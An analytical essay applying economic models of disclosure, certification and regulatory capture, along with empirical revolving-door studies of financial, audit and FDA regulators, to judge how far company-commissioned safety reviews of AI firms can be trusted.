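A strict reviewer's refusal should lower the outsider's belief from 0.60 to about 0.10. If the company publishes only favourable verdicts, an outsider who knows the review took place can treat silence as a refusal and also reach 0.10. An outsider who has never heard of the review will stay at 0.60, and one who thinks there was a 50% chance of a review should drop only to 0.48.

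Two papers from 1981 explain why hiding bad news can fail. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should expect an empty box. A seller who understands this will state the true number, even when it is low. Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but can't misreport them.

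The argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and they can check the label afterwards at no cost. He contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to check. "Our model is safe" is closer to the doctor's claim than to a count of apples. Milgrom assumed that buyers can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He acknowledged that this was extreme and suggested that later work treat the number of facts the salesman holds as unknown.

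AI companies often fail Milgrom's condition because they can keep a review secret, but some arrangements come closer to meeting it. Once readers know that an outside review of Anthropic has begun, they can draw conclusions if no public comment appears within the 30 days the company asks for. METR and Redwood Research's report marked its redactions, so readers could see where important information was missing, though not what it was.

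Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman presents the most favourable facts, and the buyer expects this and assumes that the omitted facts are no better than the worst one presented. Few readers of a company's summary of a long technical report will be as careful.

A company can also commission several reviews and publish the most favourable. Suppose it hires two strict reviewers whose errors are independent, and outsiders see only that one of them passed it. An unsound company now has a 51% chance of getting at least one pass, so outsiders' belief that the company is sound should rise only to 0.75, compared with 0.83 if it had hired one reviewer. With three reviewers, the figure is 0.70. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this practice among sellers of financial products. Agencies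 give simple products similar ratings, so sellers gain little by shopping around. Ratings of complex products vary more, and Veldkamp and Skreta showed in an earlier version of the paper that published ratings can then be too high even if every agency is unbiased. Experts disagree widely about how to test advanced AI, so the temptation to shop for a verdict should be strong there too.

Company-paid review has one advantage over review commissioned by the public. Stahl and Strausz (2017) pointed out that buyers learn nothing about a product from a missing certificate when they arrange certification themselves, but can infer that the seller may have something to hide when the seller arranges it. Buyers can draw this inference only if they know that the seller could have obtained a certificate.

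### What keeps a paid certifier honest

Even an honest certifier may choose to reveal little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that in a range of settings a certifier without competitors does best by disclosing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. It can still keep much of the gain from trade, because buyers distrust sellers without a certificate and sellers will therefore pay for one. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Announcing only that a committee has approved a model resembles this minimal disclosure, and a company with one permanent committee has no competing reviewer to offer more detail.

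The usual answer to the threat of capture is that reviewers have reputations to protect. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, worked out when this is enough. In his model a different producer arrives in each period with a product whose quality, between 0 and 1, only the producer knows. The certifier can test it honestly for a fee or sell it a top rating for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and they never again trust a certifier who has misled them. The certifier stays honest if

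δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p).

The left side is the value of future honest work. The fee is p, the cost of a test is c, 1 − 2p is the share of producers who will pay for an honest test, and δ is how much the certifier values income one period later relative to income now. The right side is the gain from cheating. A producer will pay at most 1 − p for a false top rating, and λ is the fraction of that payment's value that reaches the certifier. It is below 1 when the bribe is indirect, such as a consulting contract.

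If testing is free and bribes keep their full value, the fee most favourable to honesty is about 0.29, higher than the 0.25 that would earn an honest monopolist the most. At 0.29, one bribe is worth almost six periods of honest profit, so only a certifier who expects plenty of future work will refuse it. Strausz concluded that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron accounting scandal, might make capture more likely by reducing what auditors could expect to earn from staying honest.

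This result is hard to reconcile with the common view that an independent reviewer should be paid little and hired once. A former official who leads a single inquiry has no future fees to lose. Higher pay would help only if it didn't depend on which verdict the reviewer gave and if the reviewer would lose it after giving a false one. When the company under review decides whether to rehire the reviewer, the reviewer may instead lose the work for being strict.

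Strausz also assumed that every false rating comes to light. If only one in ten did, a rough extension of his formula suggests that deterring a bribe would take future work worth nearly sixty periods of profit instead of six. AI companies release a few major models a year, and a dangerous flaw may stay hidden for a long time or never cause visible harm. So reputation should restrain AI reviewers less than it restrains a testing laboratory whose mistakes customers soon notice.

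Credit rating agencies defended themselves with the reputation argument after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010, saying that careless ratings would have been too dangerous for their business. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this defence in a formal model in *Rating the raters* and concluded that it holds only under limited conditions. They proposed replacing payment by the issuer with a "platform-pays" system. By the logic of Strausz's formula, the danger is greatest when one lucrative kind of work outweighs everything else the reviewer could lose. A reviewer with a secure income outside AI would have less to gain from pleasing the industry.

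Reputation is an even weaker check on reviewers when their audience is gullible. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) presents a model in which agencies inflate ratings more when a larger fraction of investors take them at face value, or when the agencies have less to lose from a damaged reputation. Bouvard and Levy (2018) showed that concern for its reputation may even lead a certifier to lower the quality of its information, which makes sense if a reputation for strictness drives away customers who expect to fail.

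Cole and Cooley are more optimistic in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay, and the remaining distortion arises because buyers can keep ratings private. Their conclusion is plausible for ordinary bonds, where investors can compare thousands of ratings with later defaults, but AI safety committees have no comparable record.

A sense of public duty might keep a reviewer honest where reputation can't. *Honest versus misleading certification* models a certifier who cares about both revenue and social welfare, and finds that certification can be honest only if the certifier cares more about welfare than revenue. This is probably the best theoretical reason to appoint people who spent their careers in public service. But outsiders can't observe motives directly, and a company that wants a lenient reviewer can also find one with a long government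 career.

### Verdicts against type

Calvert, a political scientist, showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker may sometimes prefer biased advice. Myers (1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. When advisers oppose a plan they would normally favour, they give a leader a warning that a neutral adviser could not.

The table illustrates this from the same starting belief of 0.60 and adds two reviewers to the example. One is a lenient expert, who overlooks many faults but almost never fails a sound company. The other is a known sceptic, who often fails sound companies but rarely passes an unsound one.

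| Reviewer | Passes a sound company | Passes an unsound company | Belief after a pass | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Captive | 95% | 90% | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Lenient expert | 99.5% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Known sceptic | 60% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.39 |

A refusal from the lenient expert is stronger evidence that a company is unsound than a refusal from the strict reviewer, and the sceptic's approval is the strongest evidence of soundness in the table. But a surprising verdict from a biased reviewer is informative only if the reviewer can tell good practices from bad. The captive reviewer is as biased as the lenient expert and rarely refuses anyone, yet it refuses sound companies almost as often as unsound ones, so its refusals are weak evidence.

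Paul Christiano's public warnings are unexpected from someone who helps oversee OpenAI, but he thought the same before he joined, so people who already knew his views should not have changed their minds much about the danger. His reasoned approval of a particular model would be more informative, but he has not published one.

Advisers may adjust what they say when they know how others will interpret it. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) studied a leader who can consult a loyal but less informed adviser and a better informed but more biased one. As the second adviser's bias grows, the leader may first dismiss the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader stops consulting the informed adviser. Executives face a similar choice between a friendly former politician and a critical scientist. Calvert showed that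 a rational person may, under certain reasonable conditions, choose sources that support an existing opinion, so a board full of sympathetic advisers doesn't prove bad faith.

### When officials expect to join the industry

Former officials differ from other paid reviewers because they may have wanted an industry job while still in government. The capture view is that such officials go easy on future employers. Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014) contrasts this with the schooling hypothesis, which holds that companies hire ex-regulators for their knowledge of complicated rules. Under this hypothesis, officials who hope for such jobs have a reason to write sophisticated rules and enforce them well.

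*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) formalized this second view. The skills officials acquire to impress the industry can also make them better regulators, and some officials will regulate aggressively to show companies how capable they are. Even the prospect of a corrupt deal can make officials look harder for faults, because they must find one before they can offer to hide it. Some of those deals will fail, and the public then benefits from the closer monitoring.

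Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, found another benefit of the revolving door in public utility regulation. If managers and regulators all leave office at the same time, neither side can count on the other to honour a long-term bargain, and the company has little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and later jobs in the industry prolong the relationship, so each side can respond to what the other did earlier. The result depends on both sides remembering and reacting to past conduct. It also concerns investment, which AI companies have little trouble attracting, so it offers little support for the revolving door in AI safety.

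Job offers can corrupt officials more effectively than bribes, according to *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023). Bribes are secret, but everyone can see whom a company hires, so a company can use its appointments to show serving officials that it rewards leniency. Appointments can also show officials that criticism is acceptable. For example, government testers who saw OpenAI's charity appoint Christiano learned that criticizing the industry publicly would not necessarily rule them out for a position there.

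The effect on the agency that officials leave may be the larger problem. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, modelled workers who choose between banking and financial regulation. Regulators get a benefit besides salary, such as a sense of public purpose, that skilled and unskilled workers value equally. Banks can pay more for skill, so the more skilled workers tend to become bankers. During a boom, the best of the remaining regulators also leave, and misconduct rises because fewer and less able regulators are watching more bankers.

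In a second version of the model, young workers join the regulator partly to acquire skills, and those who succeed move to banking in mid-career. Blocking these moves would make young workers more expensive to recruit. Under this model, the US government's small testing centre looks vulnerable to losing skilled staff to the booming AI industry, though their departures would give companies' safety reviews more capable members.

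### Predictions for former officials

If companies appoint former officials for their expertise, those officials should find more faults in the subjects they know. Paul Nakasone, for example, should raise more objections about stolen model weights than about deceptive models, including problems that staff had missed. If companies appoint them more for their names, his appointment should raise outsiders' trust equally on both subjects, because the public seldom distinguishes between them.

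An official's reputation probably matters most when the official signs the verdict and failures soon become visible. Members of a committee that never discloses its votes can avoid personal blame, so they are likely to refuse to approve a model less often than reviewers who publish under their own names. The difference is likely to be smaller for dangers that could take years to appear, since few people will remember who approved the model.

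Theories disagree about how reviewers' strictness relates to their future income. On the capture view, reviewers who hope for more work in the industry should be more lenient than those about to retire, and the lenient ones should get the better jobs. In Che's model, strict officials can get those jobs, at least where employers value competence. In Strausz's model, retirement is also a concern, because a reviewer with no future reviews to lose has less reason to resist a generous payment now. One could compare reviewers' strictness with their later careers, as the statistical studies in the next section do for financial regulators.

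A reviewer's ties to a former agency matter most when that agency still examines the company. If two strict reviewers make independent errors and both pass a company, confidence in the company should rise from 0.60 to 0.94. If the second learned the same methods and shares all the first's blind spots, the second pass adds nothing, and confidence stays at the 0.83 reached after the first. An agency that trusts a former colleague's judgement and asks fewer questions could leave the public with less information than before. In that case, the agency should run fewer tests and make fewer requests after the appointment, with no drop in incidents. If the official's contacts instead help information flow, the agency should hear about problems earlier and sometimes act on them. The balance probably varies from one post to another. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue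 Sky Blog, 2025) argues that former financial regulators' effect in the private sector depends on the agency they left and the job they took.

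## Statistical studies of financial regulators who join the industry

Economists and accounting researchers have traced thousands of financial regulators into industry jobs, which lets them test some of the predictions that the formal models leave open. Their results seem to contradict one another, partly because the researchers address different questions. Some study whether regulators are lenient with companies that may later hire them, and others study whether former regulators win favours from their old agency. A smaller group studies whether a company behaves better after hiring a former regulator.

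Only the hiring company's behaviour is directly relevant to safety reviews. A tester who was lenient with companies while in government might still become a demanding director, and one who can influence former colleagues may do nothing about their new employer's faults. Leniency in office and influence on the old agency still matter to outsiders, because they weaken government checks and make outsiders rely more on the company's own review.

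### What schooling and capture predict

The schooling hypothesis holds that companies hire ex-regulators for their knowledge of complex rules, in which case strictness shouldn't hurt an official's job prospects and may improve them. Leniency should improve those prospects if companies instead give jobs in return for favours, a form of capture that researchers call "quid pro quo".

| What researchers can observe | Schooling | Capture |
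|---|---|---|
| Officials who leave for industry | At least as strict as those who stay | More lenient than those who stay |
| Treatment of the future employer | Same as other companies | Easier than other companies |
| When officials leave | More often when enforcement is heavy | Less often when enforcement is heavy |
| After the hire | The company manages its risks better | The agency goes easier on the company |

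Both hypotheses can be true of the same official, who may be strict with every bank except the one they hope to join. The schooling hypothesis also has a downside. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) pointed out in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that officials who profit from knowing complex rules have a reason to favour rules that are too complex.

### How officials behave before they leave

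Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They compared moves in and out of the agencies with the number of severe enforcement orders each agency issued in each state and year. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, fewer officials should have left for industry when enforcement was heavy, but slightly more did. Arrivals responded about six times as strongly to enforcement as departures did, as people joined the agencies when there was more regulation to learn.

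These data can't show whether the officials who left were strict, since lenient officials can also leave in a busy year. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a Liberty Street Economics blog post by the same economists, cautions against taking the findings as conclusive.

Research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, looks more closely at individual conduct. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. The study compared their cases with those of lawyers who did not, using three signs of toughness: how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

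As a group, the lawyers who left for law firms differed from the rest only in obtaining more money in cases where the SEC collected any. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile in how often the new firm had faced the SEC was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. This scale is coarse, however, because the median lawyer's new firm had faced the SEC once in the sample, and only about a quarter of the observations involved firms that had faced it at least twice.

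A bigger weakness is that the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could do so most quietly by dropping the case before any charges. deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which are hard to drop, and found no difference. They did find some weaker outcomes among lawyers who worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or who joined firms with many SEC alumni. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) covers how the study measured both the lawyers' incentives and the quality of oversight.

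The employers in this study were also law firms, which get more business when the SEC is tough. The companies that the SEC pursues don't have that reason to want a tough regulator. An AI company that hires someone who used to test its models is more like those companies than like a law firm.

Agency heads show a similar pattern. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, studied the people who ran 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agencies whose heads moved between government and business issued 53% more enforcement actions a year than other agencies, and the sums involved were almost six times as large. Their rules were also about 45% to 60% more likely to be unusually complex, which fits the schooling hypothesis that regulators favor complex rules because these make their expertise more valuable to industry. But presidents choose agency heads, and a president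 who wants a crackdown may prefer candidates with this kind of career, so the career itself may not explain the differences.

Duchin and Wang also described a contrary result from Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, who reported in 2022 that SEC lawyers filed more enforcement actions after they became subject to tighter limits on their later jobs. If hopes of an industry job had been making the lawyers tougher, they should have filed fewer. Kalmenovitz has contributed evidence to both sides, having joined Duchin and Wang as a co-author of the later version of the agency heads paper.

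The evidence of leniency is strong for the commissioners who lead insurance regulation in each American state. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, found that 38% of them joined the insurance industry after their term. These commissioners were more lenient about insurers' solvency than the others, and insurers in their states overstated their capital by up to 10% during the 2008 financial crisis. Tenekedjieva also found that oversight was stricter where laws restricted such moves, as Emery and Faccio (2025) noted in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. This suggests that the prospect of a job mattered, even though the commissioners who moved may also have been friendlier to business from the start.

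Much of the disagreement between the two studies may be due to how visible the officials' work is. An SEC lawyer's civil case ends in a public result, so a victory can impress employers. Commissioners have wide discretion over judgements that outsiders rarely see, so they can't impress employers by making a solvency check stricter than it has to be.

Credit analysts, like regulators, judge companies that may later hire them, and researchers can compare their ratings with other agencies' ratings or with later outcomes. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. They found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no sign that the same analysts inflated other firms' ratings.

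Kempf reached a more favourable conclusion from the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's between 2000 and 2009. Analysts who left for investment banks had generally been more accurate than their colleagues, though not on securities that their future employers had underwritten. In *The Job Rating Game* (2019), a summary of the work published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Kempf estimated that accuracy improved by 38% to 44% when an analyst's chance of being hired by such a bank rose by one standard deviation. Banks may partly have been hiring analysts who were already good, so the effect of job prospects on accuracy is harder to establish than the accuracy itself.

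Patent examiners' leniency can extend beyond the firms that later hire them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a Cato Institute brief, Tabakovic and Wollmann report that American examiners granted significantly more patents to their future employers. Those patents made broader claims and were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them. To test whether examiners simply understood their future employers' technology better, the researchers also looked at nearby firms that never hired the examiners. Those firms received much of the same leniency. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

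These studies suggest that the prospect of an industry job can improve an official's work in general but corrupt it in cases involving a likely employer. An average over all of an official's cases will mostly reflect the improvement. The studies of credit analysts and patent examiners, which looked separately at cases involving the future employer, found either no improvement or favouritism in those cases.

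### Favours from the old agency

When the SEC finds a company's filing unclear or incomplete, it sends a comment letter, and the company may have to amend the filing. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers in this exchange had about 32% lower odds of amending than companies using other lawyers. Their shares also performed 3.9 percentage points better after the letter. Lawyers who had recently left the SEC accounted for these results, which the researchers attributed to familiarity with former colleagues. These lawyers' more current knowledge of what the SEC will accept may also have contributed.

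Emery and Faccio studied government contracts using data on the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms. More than half of the firms had at least one person who had worked for a federal agency. After a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its yearly chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. Appointing people who had been out of government for longer made no difference to that chance.

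This may not all be an effect of the hire, because Emery and Faccio also found some evidence that the chance of a contract was already 75% higher in the year before the appointment. They think firms tend to appoint such people when they expect to do more business with the agency. It is harder to explain the renegotiations that followed in this way. Firms became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the price increases were 24% larger. These effects came mainly from the simpler contracts, which should need less renegotiation.

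Not every study finds that regulators exchange favours with the firms that hire them. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster found little evidence that financial firms received lower fines or less regulatory attention in the two years before and after hiring an ex-regulator. They could observe only public actions, so they concluded that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

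Some officials hold government and industry positions at the same time. Heese, in a 2022 paper cited by Duchin and Wang, found that German firms faced fewer enforcement actions after they appointed serving regulators to their boards. Paul Christiano's double role at OpenAI and the government's testing centre resembles this arrangement more than an ordinary job change. His recusal at the centre removes the most direct way for him to favour OpenAI, but his role in governing the company may still affect how his colleagues at the centre feel about it.

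### Whether the hiring company behaves better

Shive and Forster provide the most relevant evidence for a safety review because they studied former regulators who had joined a company's board or senior management. Their data cover people from six regulators who held such posts at American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired one of them, firm-specific swings in its share price fell by about 7.5% of their average size. Firms also borrowed less relative to their equity, partly because they paid lower dividends. Chief risk officers and board-level risk committees were more common at firms with an ex-regulator.

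Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% on the day of the announcement, after adjustment for the industry. This rise fits both theories, since investors would welcome either expertise or favours. The fall in risk fits the schooling theory better, because a firm that had bought protection from its regulator would have less need to be careful.

Shive and Forster found no such fall in risk after firms hired executives without regulatory experience, or ex-regulators from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Most effects were stronger for hires from agencies that monitor bank risk, such as the Federal Reserve, than for hires from agencies that police markets, such as the SEC. So the match between an official's old work and the firm's problem seems to matter more than a distinguished government career.

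The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American listed companies and reports deficiencies. Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, found that large audit firms hired more PCAOB staff after bad inspections, and that those that hired more had fewer deficiencies in later inspections. But they found no significant link between these hires and better audits. They interpret this to mean that the new staff knew how to perform and document an audit to satisfy inspectors, which did not necessarily make clients' accounts more reliable.

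UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires*, which describes an earlier draft of the paper, says the data covered 104 former inspection staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), 11 audit firms and 2,361 inspections. A firm with about 16 deficiencies in an inspection hired roughly one more former PCAOB employee over the next 18 months than a firm with about nine. Firms usually hired one in that period.

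Cheating could also have improved the inspection results. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired PCAOB staff as part of an effort to learn in advance which of its audits the board would inspect. The scheme ended in several convictions and a $50 million fine, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group. Hendricks and colleagues reasoned that stolen information would help in the year of the hire, while training and new procedures would take longer to work. Results generally improved the year after the hire, so KPMG's scheme probably wasn't typical.

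Krishnan, Krishnan and Maex (2024) found in *Does audit firm hiring of former PCAOB personnel improve audit quality?* that clients of audit firms with more expertise from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, issued fewer restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Among clients with a high risk of misstatement, they also found smaller unexplained gaps between profit and cash flow and more accurate opinions on internal controls. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) quotes Maex on a plausible reason. PCAOB inspectors see the methods of many firms, while a partner who has spent a career at one firm may know only its methods and a handful of clients.

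The two findings may be compatible. If former regulators help mainly with the riskiest clients, an average over all clients could hide the benefit. Restatements are a better test than inspection scores because they show whether the accounts were wrong, though some errors are never discovered. The hires probably improved some audits, but by less than the inspection reports would suggest.

Inspection scores can also change because the inspectors change. The four largest firms' results improved sharply between 2024 and 2025, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of that happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The improvement might reflect better audits, a new inspection method or a gentler regulator. A researcher who relied on scores from those two years could easily credit new staff with an improvement caused by a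 decision at the PCAOB.

### Which companies hire, and when

All these results on company behaviour are subject to selection bias, because companies choose when to hire an ex-regulator. Those that hire one may be in trouble or already improving, and either can produce a false result.

Companies in trouble often recover somewhat on their own. Suppose an audit firm has 16 deficiencies in a year when its peers have nine, and half of the difference is bad luck. It should expect about 12 or 13 next time even if it hires nobody. If it hires someone from the PCAOB in the meantime, that person will appear to have removed three or four deficiencies.

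Hendricks and colleagues also studied hires from the board that writes American accounting standards, and found that they did not lead to better inspection results. This supports the idea that PCAOB experience in particular helps. But firms had not hired the standard setters in response to bad inspections, so there was less reason to expect a natural recovery afterward. The comparison therefore can't rule out luck as the explanation for the improvement after PCAOB hires, unless the statistical model fully accounts for each firm's earlier results.

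In the opposite case, a bank has already decided to reduce its risks, and it may appoint a risk officer, cut its dividend and recruit an ex-regulator for that reason. Shive and Forster accept that some of the hires in their data may have followed pressure from the regulator. They also looked at chief executives who gained regulatory experience when other banks elected them to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank, and found that these executives' firms did not become less risky. Perhaps a part-time seat teaches too little about supervision, but the fall in risk after firms hired ex-regulators may also have come mostly from an earlier decision to reduce risk.

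Selection can also hide a real benefit. A company that sees a scandal coming may hire an ex-regulator just before its results get worse, which will make the hire look useless or even harmful. If a law suddenly made ex-regulators harder to hire in some states but not others, researchers could compare companies across those states to separate the effect of hiring from the reasons for it. Tenekedjieva used state laws in roughly this way to study commissioners in office, but the studies of hiring companies described here had to rely on the companies' own decisions about whom to hire and when.

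### What carries over to AI companies

The eight main appointments at OpenAI and Anthropic are too few for any of these statistical methods. The selection problem is at least as bad. Christiano joined OpenAI's committee two weeks after the reports on the Hugging Face attack, when the company was already changing its security. If OpenAI has fewer incidents next year, nobody will be able to tell how much of the improvement is due to him.

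Leniency in office is more worrying in AI because there are so few employers. A credit analyst could favour one bank and still rate hundreds of other issuers accurately. A government tester who wants to work on the most advanced models can join only a handful of companies, and those are the companies whose models the tester examines, so favouring likely employers could affect most of the job. However, testers are scarce, which gives companies a reason to hire for skill, as the schooling hypothesis would predict. OpenAI's choice of a public critic fits that view.

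The schooling hypothesis applies poorly to AI companies, because the US has few settled rules for advanced AI. Most of the former officials who hold seats at these companies come from agencies that never supervised the industry. In Shive and Forster's data, a firm's risk did not fall after it hired ex-regulators from an agency that had not regulated it. That result suggests expecting little from Ben Bernanke on model safety and more from Christiano. The comparison is less fair to Paul Nakasone, because the NSA dealt with the kind of theft AI companies fear, even though it did not regulate them.

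If former staff of the government's testing centre join a company and its models then do better in the centre's tests, the models may have become safer, or the company may have learned what the testers look for. There is no long record of enforcement to compare against, so better evidence would be serious faults that come to light after the company has declared a model safe, similar to the restatements in the audit studies. Such faults are uncommon and companies don't always disclose them, so collecting enough cases could take years.

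## Studies of drug regulators' careers and advisers' payments

Drug regulation resembles AI safety reviews more closely than bank regulation does, because it involves judging whether a product is safe enough to release. In the United States, staff reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine each new drug, and the agency can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on it. Drug companies later hire some of the reviewers and pay some of the outside experts for research, speeches or advice.

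Researchers trace regulators' and advisers' ties to drug companies by combining public sources. The FDA names its reviewers in the documents it publishes for approved drugs, so researchers can look them up on LinkedIn or in medical journals to see where they went next. Advisory committee members declare their financial interests, and since 2014 a federal database has listed companies' payments to doctors. Many studies only count the ties, but a few compare them with votes or with how safe the drugs turned out to be.

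### Where reviewers and officials went

Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, tracked the careers of 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 of them left the agency, and 15 of those, or 27% of all 55, later worked or consulted for drug companies.

Political appointees leave for industry at a similar rate. *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation* (Kanter and Carpenter, 2023) tracked people appointed between 2004 and 2020 to the US health department, which includes the FDA. About 15% came directly from industry, and 32% left for it. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Study of “Revolving Door” in Washington Shows One-Third of HHS Appointees Leave* counts 766 appointees and reports that more than half of those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention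 went to industry. The share leaving for industry was similar under presidents of both parties. We found no comparable European study.

Science's *FDA's revolving door* (2018) claimed that companies often hire the staff who managed their successful applications. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a finding that drug companies later paid 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on approvals, which is known as a "pay-later conflict". That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because companies also pay many American doctors who have never advised the FDA.

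A later job or payment is evidence of leniency only if lenient people are more likely to get one, and none of these counts compares lenient reviewers with strict ones. Some writers infer bias without that comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes Bien and Prasad's result as "creating bias among FDA employees", but The Scientist's *Q&A* notes that their analysis found no impropriety. Prasad's own claim was that the prospect of such a job "may make you more likely to want to be agreeable".

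People also leave for reasons unrelated to a future employer. More than half of the FDA's top officials left over about a year around the start of the second Trump administration, according to BioSpace's *FDA's Lost Leaders* (2025). The administration forced some of them out, and many of those who left joined drug companies. An official who was forced out may never have tried to please the industry.

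### Whether the drugs turned out worse

Yang's doctoral dissertation, *The FDA Revolving Door* (2023), compared reviewers who left the FDA with those who stayed. The data cover 724 reviewers and 1,121 drug applications from 2009 to 2019. By May 2021, 142 of the reviewers, about 20%, had joined companies that had applied for approvals in that period.

Among reviewers handling the same company's drugs, those who left were no more likely than those who stayed to approve a drug without first rejecting it. Their reviews took about 15 days longer on average. Once on the market, the drugs they had reviewed drew roughly 10% more reports of adverse events (suspected harm to patients). This last result is tentative because, after controlling for other features of the drugs and reviewers, it is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. It came mainly from senior reviewers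 who left, whose drugs drew about 17% more reports than those of senior colleagues who stayed. Junior reviewers who left took longer over their reviews than junior colleagues who stayed, but their drugs drew no more reports.

Yang concluded that senior reviewers tried to win over potential employers by being lenient, and junior reviewers by working hard. The increases in review length and in the number of reports were both larger for companies near where the reviewer later found work. This fits the finding that patent examiners were also lenient with likely employers that never hired them.

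The theory is about individual reviewers, but review time and adverse events were measured for each drug, so all six reviewers of a typical drug were assigned the same values. A review can also run long because the company answers questions slowly, and a drug can have many adverse event reports because its patients are very ill. Yang adjusted for the number of Medicare patients taking each drug, which addresses only part of the problem. Yang also acknowledged that the review team makes the final approval decision together, so one reviewer may find it hard to sway.

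The same data give some reason to doubt that companies often hire their own reviewers. Only 32 of Yang's 7,352 pairings of a reviewer with an application involved a company that later hired that reviewer, so at most 32 of the 142 leavers joined a company whose application they had reviewed. Yang suggested that FDA restrictions on later jobs may have discouraged such moves, or that the sample missed some. The sample probably did miss some, because it includes fewer than half of the 1,738 reviewers named in the documents.

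The lack of data on rejections is a larger gap. The FDA keeps applications confidential until it approves them, and it denied Yang's request for the unapproved ones. Researchers therefore can't tell whether reviewers who hoped for industry jobs were less willing to block a bad drug permanently. Research on the SEC has the same gap, because the cases its lawyers dropped are never made public.

Yang also asked whether the hiring companies' drugs became safer, which matters more for AI safety reviews than how the reviewers behaved in government. Doubling the FDA review experience among a company's staff was associated with roughly 11% fewer adverse event reports for its later drugs and an increase of about two percentage points in the chance of approval without a rejection. Yang credited former junior reviewers with the safer drugs and former senior ones with the smoother approvals, but the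 dissertation's own test found no significant difference between the two groups.

This modestly supports the schooling hypothesis. Adverse events, like the corrected accounts in the audit studies, reflect real problems and not just an inspector's opinion. But selection bias could also explain this result, as in the studies of banks.

### How advisers with company ties vote

Committee votes are easier to interpret than careers because each member answers the same question on the same evidence. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of FDA drug committees at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members who had financial ties only to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under discussion, from those who also had ties to its competitors.

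The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1.49 means the odds of a vote in the sponsor's favour were 1.49 times those for a member with no ties. The last column converts each ratio into the probability of a vote in the sponsor's favour on a question where members without ties would split evenly.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
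| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sits on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

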